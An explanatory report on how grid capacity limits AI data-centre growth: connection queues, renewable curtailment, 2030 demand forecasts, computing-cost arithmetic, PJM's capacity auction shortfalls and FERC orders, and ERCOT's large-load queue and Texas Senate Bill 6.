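# Electricity as a limit on AI data-centre growth, and computing that runs on surplus renewable power

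## How a data centre gets its power, and why some power goes unused

A data centre is a building or campus that houses many servers, the computers that store data and run programs for users elsewhere. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) fill theirs with specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs). They use the chips for training, in which a model learns patterns from very large amounts of data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers requests. Both use a lot of electricity. In parts of the United States and Europe, companies can now build a data centre sooner than the local grid operator can promise to supply it. Elsewhere, wind and solar farms switch off for some hours of the year because nobody within reach can use their output.

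Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. A data centre that draws one gigawatt (GW), or one billion watts, uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy if it runs for all 8,760 hours of a year. It draws about as much power as a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The fuel bill depends on how much energy customers use, but the wires and power plants must also be able to supply enough power when demand peaks. A region can therefore have plenty of electricity over the year and still have to turn a new customer away.

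### Grid peaks and connection studies

Grids store little electricity, so output has to match demand from second to second. Planners size the plants and lines for the few hours a year when demand is highest, typically on very hot or very cold days, and add a reserve against breakdowns. Much of this equipment sits idle the rest of the time. In 2024, 42% of the capacity on ERCOT, the grid that supplies about 90% of Texas's electricity, went unused half the time, according to the Works in Progress magazine article *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). A data centre that draws the same power day and night adds its full draw to the peak hours. A grid's headroom is the new demand it can serve after covering its peak and its reserve.

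Before a large user can connect, the grid operator or local utility runs a connection study. Engineers add the new load to a computer model of the network at peak demand and look for what would fail. They check whether the region will have enough generation in its worst hours and whether the high-voltage transmission lines between the plants and the site can carry the extra power. Electricity spreads over every available path, so a new load in one county can overload a line several counties away. Engineers repeat the calculation with single lines or plants out of service, because the grid has to survive losing one. They also check the local substation, its transformers and the last few miles of line.

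American grid operators process connection requests in stages. A first study estimates the cost of upgrades to the wider network, and the customer decides whether to go on. A second study works out the physical connection and produces another quote. If the customer accepts, the two sides sign an agreement and the utility starts to build.

Much of the delay comes from the connection queue, the list of projects waiting for study. Operators have mostly taken requests in order of arrival and charged little for them, so developers file speculative requests or file the same project in several places. Each study assumes that the upgrades triggered by earlier projects will exist. When an earlier project drops out, the operator may have to redo the later studies, and developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they submitted since 2000. Works in Progress describes an extreme case in which a restudy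 raised the upgrade bill of a 242-megawatt wind project from $33.5 million to $99 million when the project was already operating. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for its connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Users of power wait in a separate queue that works in much the same way, but their waiting times may differ.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission in the United States, identified similar problems for large users in June 2026. According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), FERC found that existing processes were not designed for large, concentrated loads, that studies do not fit developers' timelines, and that some requests may be speculative or duplicates. Latitude Media reported that FERC ordered every regional grid operator except ERCOT to justify or revise its rules. The orders set no national standard and do not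 cover utilities outside the regional markets, according to the law firm Linklaters.

Even with a faster study, construction can take years. The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines as bottlenecks on a timeline of two to six years. Epoch AI found that the sites it tracks reached 1 GW between 1 and 3.6 years after construction began. New transmission lines are the slowest to build. Renewable power plants take one to five years and transmission can take three to five times longer, according to the agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026).

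A customer can sometimes connect sooner by accepting a less certain supply. A firm connection entitles the customer to power at all hours, so the customer has to wait until the grid can provide it even when most strained. A non-firm connection lets the grid operator cut the supply at agreed times, and the customer can often connect before the upgrades are complete. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* reports that FERC has ordered an interim non-firm service for PJM, the grid operator for the mid-Atlantic states and part of the Midwest, where a large data centre taking full service would probably have to wait for every necessary upgrade. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of renewable plants, storage and large users are stalled in grid queues, and IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that flexible connections and better grid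 technology could bring in up to 1,600 GW of them in the near term. The queues presumably include many projects that developers will drop, if American withdrawal rates are any guide.

### Why wind and solar farms switch off

In the wholesale markets of the United States and Europe, each plant offers its output at a price. The operator calls on the cheapest plants first until supply meets demand, and the last plant needed sets the price for all of them. Wind and solar farms burn no fuel, so they are among the first called on. Operators still curtail them, meaning they have them produce less than the wind or sun would allow, for two main reasons.

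One reason power goes unused is congestion. Suppose the wind farms in a rural district can produce 3 GW, the district itself uses 1 GW, and the line to the nearest city can carry 1.5 GW. The remaining 0.5 GW goes unused, even if the city is burning gas at that hour. In markets that price power by location, the price is then high in the city, where a gas plant is the last one needed and sets the price, and around zero in the district, where a wind farm sets it. Works in Progress reports that congestion and similar inefficiencies cost American grids $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before.

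Power can also go unused because a whole region produces more than it needs, for instance around noon on a mild, sunny day when few people need heating or cooling and some other plants are slow or costly to stop. Peak solar output on ERCOT rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. Over roughly the same years, the value of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93% of its value in the most expensive hour to 39%.

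Prices can also drop below zero. American tax law gives qualifying renewable plants a credit of $30 for each megawatt-hour (MWh) they produce, so a wind farm that receives it gains by running at any price above minus $30 and can bid below zero. If enough farms do this in the same hour, the market price turns negative. Batteries reduce both the surplus and the negative prices by charging when power is cheap, and ERCOT's battery output grew from almost none in 2020 to 8.6 GW by October 2025. But IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output will rise by about 1,000 TWh a year worldwide, and some of that will go to waste wherever power lines and batteries don't keep up.

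### How much electricity AI uses, and the forecasts for 2030

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. Sites built mainly for AI used 155 TWh of that, or about a third, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American industry research body, gives a lower share for AI of 15–25%. EPRI counts AI work in American data centres, whereas the IEA figure counts all the electricity used by AI-focused sites worldwide.

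Forecasters use different methods to reach their totals for 2030. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory start from equipment. They take the servers and AI chips that manufacturers have shipped or expect to ship, estimate how much power each one draws, and add cooling. They do not model grid limits, so their result is closer to what the equipment would use if all of it could be connected to the grid. EPRI starts from building projects. Its low case assumes that developers finish most sites now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning, and its high case includes all the advanced projects and 30% of the early ones. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) extends the recent trend, in which power needs have roughly doubled every year.

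| Forecast | Area | Recent use | 2030 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh | All data centres, without cryptocurrency mining; allows for supply bottlenecks |
| Smith and colleagues | US | 192 TWh (2024) | 649 TWh (range 521–843) | Equipment shipments, without cryptocurrency mining |
| EPRI | US | 177–192 TWh (2024) | 380–790 TWh | Projects built and planned, with cryptocurrency mining |
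| Ostrovsky | US, AI only | not given | 100 GW | Past growth continued |

The IEA raised its own figure to 1,000 TWh in its November outlook, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). It also expects the world to add about 120 GW of data centres by 2030, three-quarters of it (some 90 GW) for AI, which already draws tens of gigawatts. Ostrovsky's 100 GW is not directly comparable with the IEA's 90 GW, because it is a total for the United States that includes sites already running. Both forecasts could come true only if most of the world's AI capacity were in the United States. EPRI's numbers also need care, because announced capacity shows what is in the pipeline but is a poor forecast of peak demand, as Blanford, Wilson and colleagues warn in *Powering Intelligence*. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, calls an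 announcement a claim on power and regards the top of such ranges as unrealistic because operators have strong reasons to become more efficient.

Annual totals also understate how much grid capacity data centres need. Smith and colleagues' 649 TWh is an average draw of 74 GW, but they estimate that sites use only about half of the connection capacity they request, mostly because of spare equipment and maintenance. On that basis, American data centres would need 148 GW of connections in 2030. Demand is also concentrated in certain places, with data centres using more than 20% of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's.

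### What an hour of computing costs

Whether cheap surplus power can attract data centres depends on how much of their cost is power. A simple formula gives the cost of computing for each MWh the site uses:

cost per MWh = K/u + p

Here p is the price of power and u is utilisation, the share of the year's hours in which the equipment runs. K is the cost of the equipment per hour of its life, including idle hours. Dividing K by u gives the equipment cost per hour of running, which covers the idle hours too.

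Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a large AI site at about $30 billion per GW of total facility power, or $30 million per MW. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers last five years, or 43,800 hours. Dividing the cost per MW by those hours gives a K of about $685 per MWh. Bulk power costs very roughly $50 per MWh. At a utilisation of 71%, the average of four estimates that Epoch AI uses in a separate cost model, K/u is $965 per MWh and the total cost, including power, is $1,015. Halving the price of power would save $25 per MWh, while raising utilisation from 71% to 80% would save over $100.

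Electricity remains a small share of the total cost when better inputs are used. Epoch AI's cost model uses a price of $83 per MWh for delivered power and includes staff, taxes and a return on the money invested. It gives a total of $8.5 million a year for each megawatt of computing equipment, which implies a K of about $790 and puts electricity at around 7% of the cost. The assumed life of the chips matters far more than the price of power. For a 1 GW site, the model gives about $13 billion a year if the chips last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. Newer hardware also costs more. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports an estimate of $35 billion per GW from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles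 AI servers, expects up to $47 billion with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. These estimates do not all measure the gigawatt at the same point, and some may leave out part of the building. Still, $47 billion over five years would put K near $1,070, so $685 is a cautious figure.

Because K is so much larger than p, a late connection costs more than expensive electricity. A finished 1 GW site that stands idle for a year wastes about $6 billion of equipment life, while a full year's power at $50 per MWh costs $438 million. Paying double for power over all five years would add $2.2 billion, about the same as a little over four months of standing idle. Building new generation is also affordable at this scale, since Goldman Sachs assumes a cost of $2,500 per kilowatt, or $2.5 billion per GW, about a twelfth of the cost of the site. The $6 billion figure is a worst case, because a developer who knows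 that the power will come late can order the chips later. The developer would still lose a year of sales or research, which is harder to price but substantial for companies whose largest training runs could need 10 GW by the end of the decade.

Buyers therefore pay more to get power sooner. Ostrovsky similarly concludes that operators who can afford the chips will probably find the money for the power. This also makes computing on surplus electricity hard to justify, because for a site that could otherwise run all year, even free power does not make up for losing more than about 7% of its hours.

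## Northern Virginia and the mid-Atlantic grid

Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, most of it in Loudoun County, at the western edge of the Washington suburbs. In the early 1990s network companies set up MAE-East, one of the first exchanges where internet providers passed traffic to one another, in the same suburbs. They laid a great deal of fibre around it, which attracted data centres because servers near an exchange can reach many networks cheaply and with little delay. The federal government and its contractors were nearby customers, and Loudoun had open land within reach of the cables. Virginia also exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on equipment, which saves a lot for companies that replace servers every few years. Cloud companies kept building beside their existing sites because they like to run several data centres close together, so that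 one can take over when another fails.

Electricity was also easy to get. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, and serves 67 million people. American electricity demand hardly grew for much of the 2000s and 2010s, and PJM had more power plants than it needed, so a new data centre could draw on existing plants and lines.

In 2022 Dominion Energy, the local utility, warned developers around Ashburn, in Loudoun, that its transmission lines could not carry full power to new sites for several years. Generating capacity has since become short across the region too. PJM, the grid operator, expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and data centres account for 30 GW of that, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). Buckeye, an Ohio electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth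 in Dominion's territory had led to some $12 billion of transmission spending across PJM. AES Ohio forecasts 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak. Developers keep filing requests, although across the country the sites they announce are often not where the grid has spare capacity.

### What PJM buys in its capacity auction

PJM owns no power plants. It pays their owners for the energy the plants produce. It also pays them separately, through a capacity auction, for promising that their plants will be available in a particular delivery year (June to May), whether or not the plants run. PJM aims to hold the auction three years ahead, but after delays it held the latest one less than two years ahead.

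PJM forecasts the highest demand in the delivery year, including the data centres it expects to be running by then, and adds a reserve large enough that the grid should run short no more than once in ten years. The total is the reliability requirement.

PJM then works out how much power it can count on from each plant in a shortage. A gas plant can break down or lose its fuel in a cold spell, and a solar farm produces nothing after dark, so planners count only part of a plant's maximum output, called its accredited capacity. Plants in the region can produce 202,288 MW in total, according to the announcement of PJM's July results (PJM, 2026). The auction and the utilities that opt out of it to supply themselves together secured 149,182 MW of accredited capacity, some of it from customers who are paid to cut their use. Wind made up 2% of this accredited capacity and solar 1%.

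As in the energy market, PJM takes the cheapest offers first and pays every seller it accepts the same price, in dollars per megawatt per day. The auction clears where the offers meet a demand curve that PJM publishes beforehand, so the price is high when capacity is scarce and low when there is a surplus. An area can clear at a higher price if the lines into it cannot bring in enough power. In the 2025/26 auction, the Baltimore area cleared at $466.35, while the price across PJM was $269.92 (Phillips, *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*). PJM recovers the cost from the companies that sell electricity to homes and businesses, largely according to their customers' share of peak demand.

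When supply is tight, the price becomes very sensitive to the demand forecast. Owners have already offered nearly every existing plant, and few developers can finish a new one before the delivery year starts, so a few extra gigawatts of expected demand can raise the price of all the capacity PJM buys.

### The shortfalls of 2027/28 and 2028/29

The table gives the prices listed in The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (2026).

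| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Short of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (at the cap) | No |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (at the cap) | About 6,500 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (at the cap) | 6,831 MW |

The total went from $2.2 billion for 2024/25 to $16.4 billion for 2028/29. Customers pay somewhat less, because some suppliers own plants or have fixed-price contracts. After the ninefold jump for 2025/26, PJM worked with the governors of its states to set a price cap and floor, which FERC extended in April 2026 (Troutman Energy Report, 2026). PJM's simulation puts the 2028/29 price without the cap at $554.72 and the cost at $29.7 billion (Phillips, 2026, *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*).

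The 2027/28 auction, held in December 2025, cleared about 134,500 MW and was the first in which the whole region fell short of its requirement. The 2028/29 auction, held in July 2026, cleared 138,318 MW, but the shortfall grew. Most of the extra supply came from existing plants, as PJM raised the accreditation of some gas plants, owners converted coal units to gas, and some units that were not in the previous auction took part. New plants and upgrades added only 525 MW, while the forecast peak rose by about 2,000 MW. Owners had offered 139,595 MW, so PJM would have been more than 5,500 MW short even if it had bought every offer. A higher price cap might have brought a few more offers, but it could not have produced new plants in under two years.

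PJM expects to hold a reserve of 14.7% above peak demand in 2028/29, against a target of about 20%. This shortfall does not make blackouts certain, but it leaves PJM with less spare capacity if a heatwave coincides with plant failures. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* reports that the Department of Energy issued an emergency order in May, when PJM expected reserves of less than 5,800 MW during a heatwave. The order let PJM call on large users with backup generators as a last resort before rolling blackouts.

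High capacity prices have done little to slow data-centre growth, because capacity is a small part of a data centre's costs. At $325 per MW-day, a site drawing a steady 1 GW pays about $119 million a year for capacity, roughly 2% of its $6 billion in annual equipment depreciation. High prices are also a weaker incentive to build power plants than they appear. A plant with 1 GW of accredited capacity would earn the same $119 million a year from capacity but cost around $2.5 billion to build, and the auction guarantees the price for only one year.

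### The dispute over bills

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, blames data centres for much of the increase. Its president, Joseph Bowring, attributed $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in the latest auction to them, and their share of the $63.6 billion from the last four auctions was nearly half, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). In November the firm put the four-auction figure at $29.4 billion, or 46%. That figure is the increase in everyone's charges from including forecast data-centre demand, and data centres do not pay most of it. Phillips advises care with the July figure, which was preliminary, and notes that Bowring has argued for a separate auction for data centres. Tom's Hardware reports that the monitor has also attributed a 75.5% rise in the region's wholesale power costs to data-centre demand.

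Others think PJM's forecasts and models are at fault. Consumer advocates from Maryland, Ohio, Delaware, Illinois and Pennsylvania argue that the demand forecast relies on data centres that may never open. If they are right, customers are paying now to reserve capacity for data centres that will not exist. In January 2026 PJM lowered its forecast of the 2030 peak only slightly, by 875 MW.

The research firm SemiAnalysis makes a different criticism. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) describe spending six months reconstructing the study that PJM uses to decide how much and what kind of capacity it needs. They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and they also blame the design of the auction. Only the firm's clients have access to the working reconstruction, so the estimate is hard for outsiders to check.

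These explanations can all be partly true. If PJM's model overstates the need for capacity and data centres add to that need, correcting either problem would lower the price for everybody. Adding the monitor's $29.4 billion to SemiAnalysis's $12 billion would therefore count some of the same dollars twice. PJM's board accepts that data-centre demand is a root cause of the supply gap, according to Maryland's consumer advocate, so the argument is mainly about the remedy.

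Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, however, found that growth in load went with lower average retail prices in 2020–25. This makes sense where a grid has spare capacity, because much of a bill pays for wires and plants whose cost hardly changes with use, and a new customer spreads that cost over more units of energy. PJM no longer has that spare capacity. The first high auction price took effect only in June 2025, near the end of the period studied, so the finding is weak evidence of what customers in PJM pay now. The average price across all customers can also fall while household bills rise.

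The effect on households varies by state because state regulators decide how utilities divide the cost. In June 2025 New Jersey's utility board said capacity prices were the main reason monthly bills there were rising by $22.67 to $28.02, The Energy News Beat reports. Maryland's consumer advocate expected customers of one utility, Pepco, to pay $2.50 a month more in 2026/27 and customers of another, BGE, to pay $3.36 less after credits. Maryland has few data centres, but its customers pay the regional capacity price and share the cost of new transmission lines. The advocate estimates that lines needed for data centres elsewhere will add about $1.6 billion to their bills over ten years.

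The next auction covers 2029/30, and PJM has scheduled it for 9–15 December 2026. The monitor warns that forecast data centres could add another $5–10 billion to the auction's cost. On 27 November the consumer advocates asked FERC to postpone the auction until PJM removes data centres from the forecast or FERC rules on their complaint. They wanted a decision by 8 December, the day before bidding opens. PJM opposes any delay. Its board chair, Paula Conboy, argued that PJM is already short of capacity and committing less would hurt reliability, and that the cap will keep costs from rising above current levels.

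### PJM's plans for supply and for shortages

PJM has had little power to slow the arrival of large loads. Its market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM may connect new data centres only when it can serve them reliably. FERC denied the complaint, finding that the monitor had not shown PJM's rules to be unjust, according to a summary by the New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC, 2026). RTO Insider reports that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed with the monitor that PJM lacked a way to manage load growth but opposed rationing connections. PJM chose to let everyone connect and filed separate plans to buy more supply and to share out any shortage.

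The supply plan is a one-time "backstop" purchase of up to 6,831 MW of new capacity, the size of the latest shortfall. According to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026), sellers would receive the prices they bid, up to an average of $555 per MW-day, for as long as 15 years. Their plants would have to be running by the 2032/33 delivery year. A contract of that length gives a builder far more certainty than a one-year price. Buying the full amount at the maximum average price would cost about $1.38 billion a year, before counting what the new plants earn in the ordinary auctions.

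The main objection is over who pays. PJM's original plan divided the cost among local utility areas and then among all the customers in each. Maryland's consumer advocate calculated that the state's customers could owe up to $562 million (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). The Department of Energy told FERC that large loads, not households, must pay for the power their projects need. On 29 September FERC accepted most of the design but suspended the purchase until 28 February 2027, partly because PJM had not justified its division of the cost. PJM's amended plan, filed on 29 October, would divide the cost according to how much large loads in each area grow between summer 2026 and 2028/29. PJM now hopes to start buying on 1 March 2027.

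PJM's plan for shortages, filed on 13 August, was the Interim Resource Adequacy Service, a non-firm service for large loads that bring no supply of their own. PJM (2026) had argued in July that growth of up to 70 GW in large loads by 2038 made such a tool necessary. The service would have applied to new sites of 50 MW or more that had not secured capacity by 1 June 2027. These sites could still have connected if they agreed to reduce their load in a shortage before PJM called on the customers it already pays to use less. A site could have avoided this by building or contracting for new capacity equal to its needs, an option PJM called "bring your own new capacity". PJM also planned to stop buying capacity for large loads that brought none, starting with the 2029/30 auction, which would have kept those loads from raising the price for others.

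PJM could not have made the cuts itself, because it has no authority to switch off individual customers. It would have assigned each affected area an amount of load to cut, and states and local utilities would have decided which sites to cut, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*. Affected customers would have received an hourly payment at half the penalty rate that PJM applies to its existing demand-response programmes in an emergency.

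On 9 October FERC rejected most of this plan, including the interim service and the rules on bringing new capacity. It held that the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). States regulate sales of electricity to final customers, and a rule about which data centres lose power in a shortage comes close to regulating those sales. The decision left PJM with no standing rule to cut power to new data centres first. This is partly why the consumer advocates turned to the December auction, in which PJM still plans to buy capacity for those data centres.

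### The federal order of 18 June 2026

In a separate case, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC in October 2025 for a single national rule for connecting loads of 20 MW or more, under which those loads would pay the whole cost of the network upgrades they need. FERC instead sent "show cause" orders to six regional operators, each stating FERC's preliminary view that the operator's rules are unjust. According to National Law Review's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026), the orders did not themselves change any rules.

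PJM's order concerns new commercial or industrial customers that draw at least 50 MW at a single site and connect to lines above 69 kilovolts. It gave PJM and the companies that own the region's transmission lines 60 days to respond on four points:

- how large loads apply for service, how PJM studies them, and what they must do once running;
- how much the network upgrades for each large load cost, with a standard contract to keep that cost away from other customers;
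- what service PJM offers to flexible loads that agree to limit their use of the grid at certain times;
- what terms apply to power plants that serve a large load nearby.

FERC also asked PJM to report within 30 days on how it would find enough generation. PJM's *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026) described the backstop, the interim service and a fast track that lets up to ten large power projects a year skip the ordinary queue. FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

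In a related case, FERC had already told PJM to offer data centres built beside a power plant three new kinds of transmission service: the interim non-firm service, and two that cover a contracted amount of power from the grid, one firm and one non-firm. All three concern capacity on the transmission lines, whereas PJM's interim service concerned whether there were enough power plants, so a site may have enough transmission capacity but too little generation, or the reverse.

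On 5 June FERC accepted a plan for non-firm service in another region. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in the central plains, will let large loads connect early and, for up to seven years, take power when it is available. The time limit gives customers a reason to arrange firm supply. The plan offers a form of transmission service, which FERC regulates, and this may be why it fared better than PJM's attempt to have utilities cut power to their retail customers.

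PJM responded to the June order on 16 November with a plan called Fast Energization. Under the plan, PJM would study new power plants and large loads together and cut the study time from two years to one (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026). Applicants would have to show they were ready and put up money sooner, which should discourage speculative requests. The plan would also extend the three new transmission services to large loads in general. A joint study would show which upgrades each data centre needs, so states and utilities could bill the companies directly for them.

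The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told PJM's board in October that a combined study could complicate the process and cause longer delays, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. The objection has some force, because a group study can stall when one large project drops out, and plants and data centres would now share that risk. The other five operators have filed plans that differ on cost, load reductions and whether a project must bring its own supply, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). The orders do not cover Texas, where developers have asked for more power than the grid can serve.

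FERC has not yet ruled on PJM's plan. PJM has asked for a decision within 120 days and wants the new transmission services to start on 16 March 2027. It expects to open the first application window for the faster study in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). A data centre that applies then would get its study results around the end of 2028 at the earliest, and any new lines it needs would take longer.

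## Texas: more requests than the grid can serve

Texas offered developers a faster route to power than Virginia. ERCOT has only weak links to neighbouring grids, so FERC does not regulate its market. A single state agency, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, oversees both the wholesale market and the local utilities. The commission can therefore decide which data centres lose power first in a shortage, which PJM could not do without intruding on the states' authority.

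### Why developers chose Texas

Texas produces more gas and more wind power than any other state, and its solar output is growing quickly. ERCOT also connects new power plants faster than PJM does. It mainly studies the local connection and curtails a plant later if lines further away fill up, which puts plants on the grid sooner but wastes more wind and solar power. Large users of power could also connect easily, because ERCOT did not review them separately until 2022.

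ERCOT runs an energy-only market with no capacity auction, so power plants earn their money from the energy and reserves they sell. Prices can rise to $5,000 per MWh in the few hours when supply is short, which is meant to encourage investors to build plants. A 1 GW data centre in Texas avoids the $119 million a year it would pay for capacity in PJM, but it risks paying very high prices in a shortage unless it has a fixed-price contract. Computing costs roughly $1,000 per MWh including equipment, so many sites would save money by stopping when power costs $5,000, but not at the ordinary price of about $50.

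Large customers in Texas can also avoid much of the cost of transmission. Each pays according to what it draws during the grid's summer peaks, so a site that cuts its load on the hottest afternoons pays a much smaller share, according to McEntush of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In July 2026 regulators proposed to count all 12 monthly peaks instead and to charge large loads as if they ran at full capacity, which would remove most of the saving.

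### How the queue reached 474 GW

ERCOT's list of large loads waiting to connect totalled 38.1 GW in September 2022, according to LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unsigned compilation of ERCOT's slides. It grew to 63 GW by the end of 2024 and, according to *Large Load Update* (Henry, 2026), to over 200 GW by October 2025, when 80 of the projects were larger than 1 GW each. In March 2026 ERCOT added 137 new submissions at once, totalling about 140 GW. The list reached 474 GW in June, about 90% of it data centres, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to a Texas Senate committee. The most the grid has ever supplied at once is a little over 90 GW.

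Very little of this load exists yet. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* breaks down the 445.8 GW that ERCOT counted in April. Developers had submitted no study for 321 GW, partly because many of those requests were only weeks old. ERCOT was reviewing another 93.7 GW, and 22 GW had met its requirements. It had approved a further 3.2 GW to switch on, but that load was not yet running. Only 5.9 GW, or 1.3%, was in use.

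Still, Commission head Thomas Gleeson said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", and ERCOT's own chief executive expected less growth than the official forecast (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project*). McEntush writes that developers routinely file for several sites at once and that many have no customer and have never run a data centre.

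A place in the queue is cheap compared with the cost of waiting. Under rules that took effect on 8 October, a developer pays a flat $100,000 for the study and a deposit of $50,000 per MW, or $50 million for a 1 GW campus. If the project falls two years behind, ERCOT can give its capacity to others, but the developer loses only 20% of the deposit, plus whatever the utility has already spent. That 20% is $10 million, while the equipment in a finished 1 GW site loses about $16 million in value each day it sits idle. A company that needs one site therefore has good reason to apply for three and drop two. Holding a place cost even less before these rules.

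### The first group study

ERCOT used to study large loads one at a time, under rules written for 40 to 50 of them. Between January and mid-November 2025, it received 225 new requests.

On 18 June 2026 the Commission approved a group study called Batch Zero, which covers loads of 75 MW or more. ERCOT models all the qualifying projects on the grid together and works out how much load each area can reliably support. It then gives each project an amount of power for each year from 2028 to 2032 and lists the lines the grid needs. Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026) describes a separate route for customers who let ERCOT reduce their load when local lines are full.

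To enter, most developers had to have a qualifying study by 10 July and submit a dynamic model, which simulates how the site's electrical equipment reacts to a fault on the grid. Many data centres switch to backup power at the first dip in voltage to protect their hardware. If several do so together, the grid suddenly has too much generation, and the resulting rise in frequency can damage equipment or make power plants disconnect. Under some conditions, ERCOT's grid can withstand the loss of only about 3.2 GW of load at once, and in June ERCOT found that four groups of large loads might exceed that limit. Only about 18% of the 290 dynamic models it had reviewed by August were acceptable at first (ERCOT, 2026).

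In September ERCOT provisionally sorted the projects into three groups, with totals that National Law Review reports.

| Group | Projects | Load | Treatment in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 GW | Modelled at its full size, with no further rationing |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 GW | May get all of its request, part of it, or nothing until a later study |
| Excluded | 373 | 302.2 GW | Must wait for a later study |

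The groups add up to 496.5 GW, more than the June total, probably because ERCOT counted them later. In a first sort in July, ERCOT left out 315 projects (274 GW) because they lacked a qualifying study and 47 (20 GW) because they lacked a dynamic model. Some of these projects may have land, money and a customer but have applied too late, so the 302.2 GW does not measure speculative demand. The projects left out can apply again in summer 2027.

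Base load is better evidence of what companies will build. Depending on how a project qualified, its developer may have had to swear that it had ordered equipment with long delivery times, signed a building contract, obtained approvals for the site and found a customer. According to Webb (2026), in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*, state officials believed that about 65 GW of load was most likely to be built by 2032. That increase would equal more than 70% of the record peak. If these sites used only half the capacity they request, as Smith and colleagues estimate for the country as a whole, they would add about 33 GW. PJM, which runs a much larger grid, expects data centres to add about as much by 2030.

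Individual companies have had to lower their expectations. Utility Dive reports that Oncor, the state's largest utility, had a pipeline of nearly 300 GW, of which about 44 GW qualified for the study. The developer Galaxy (2026) received base-load status for two projects, totalling 1,630 MW, that already had approval. ERCOT put Galaxy's other three projects, totalling 2.6 GW, in the studied group, including a 700 MW project that Galaxy had submitted as base load.

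The group study mainly determines who can use the transmission lines, and it doesn't require anyone to build power plants. Developers have asked to connect 463 GW of new generation and storage, but 72% of it is solar and batteries, which help less on a long winter night. A data centre could therefore be allocated transmission capacity and still connect to a grid that runs short of power.

### Senate Bill 6 and the Freestone campus

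Texas responded to such shortages with Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. It applies mainly to loads of 75 MW or more, though the Commission may lower the threshold. An applicant must prove that it controls its site, pay for most of the grid upgrades it needs and tell the utility about its backup generators. It must also disclose any similar request it has made elsewhere in Texas, so that planners can avoid counting the same project more than once.

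The Commission softened the detailed rules before adopting them. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that it dropped a non-refundable fee proposed in March and gave projects more time to meet construction milestones. In November the Commission's staff proposed a standard contract that would make each customer pay the full cost of its connection and a minimum monthly bill based on the peak demand it signed up for. The minimum bill would make it more expensive to request too much power, which the deposit hardly does.

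The law also lets ERCOT tell large loads with backup generators to use them or cut their demand in an emergency. Utilities must be able to disconnect new large loads when ERCOT orders blackouts, which would reduce or prevent power cuts to homes.

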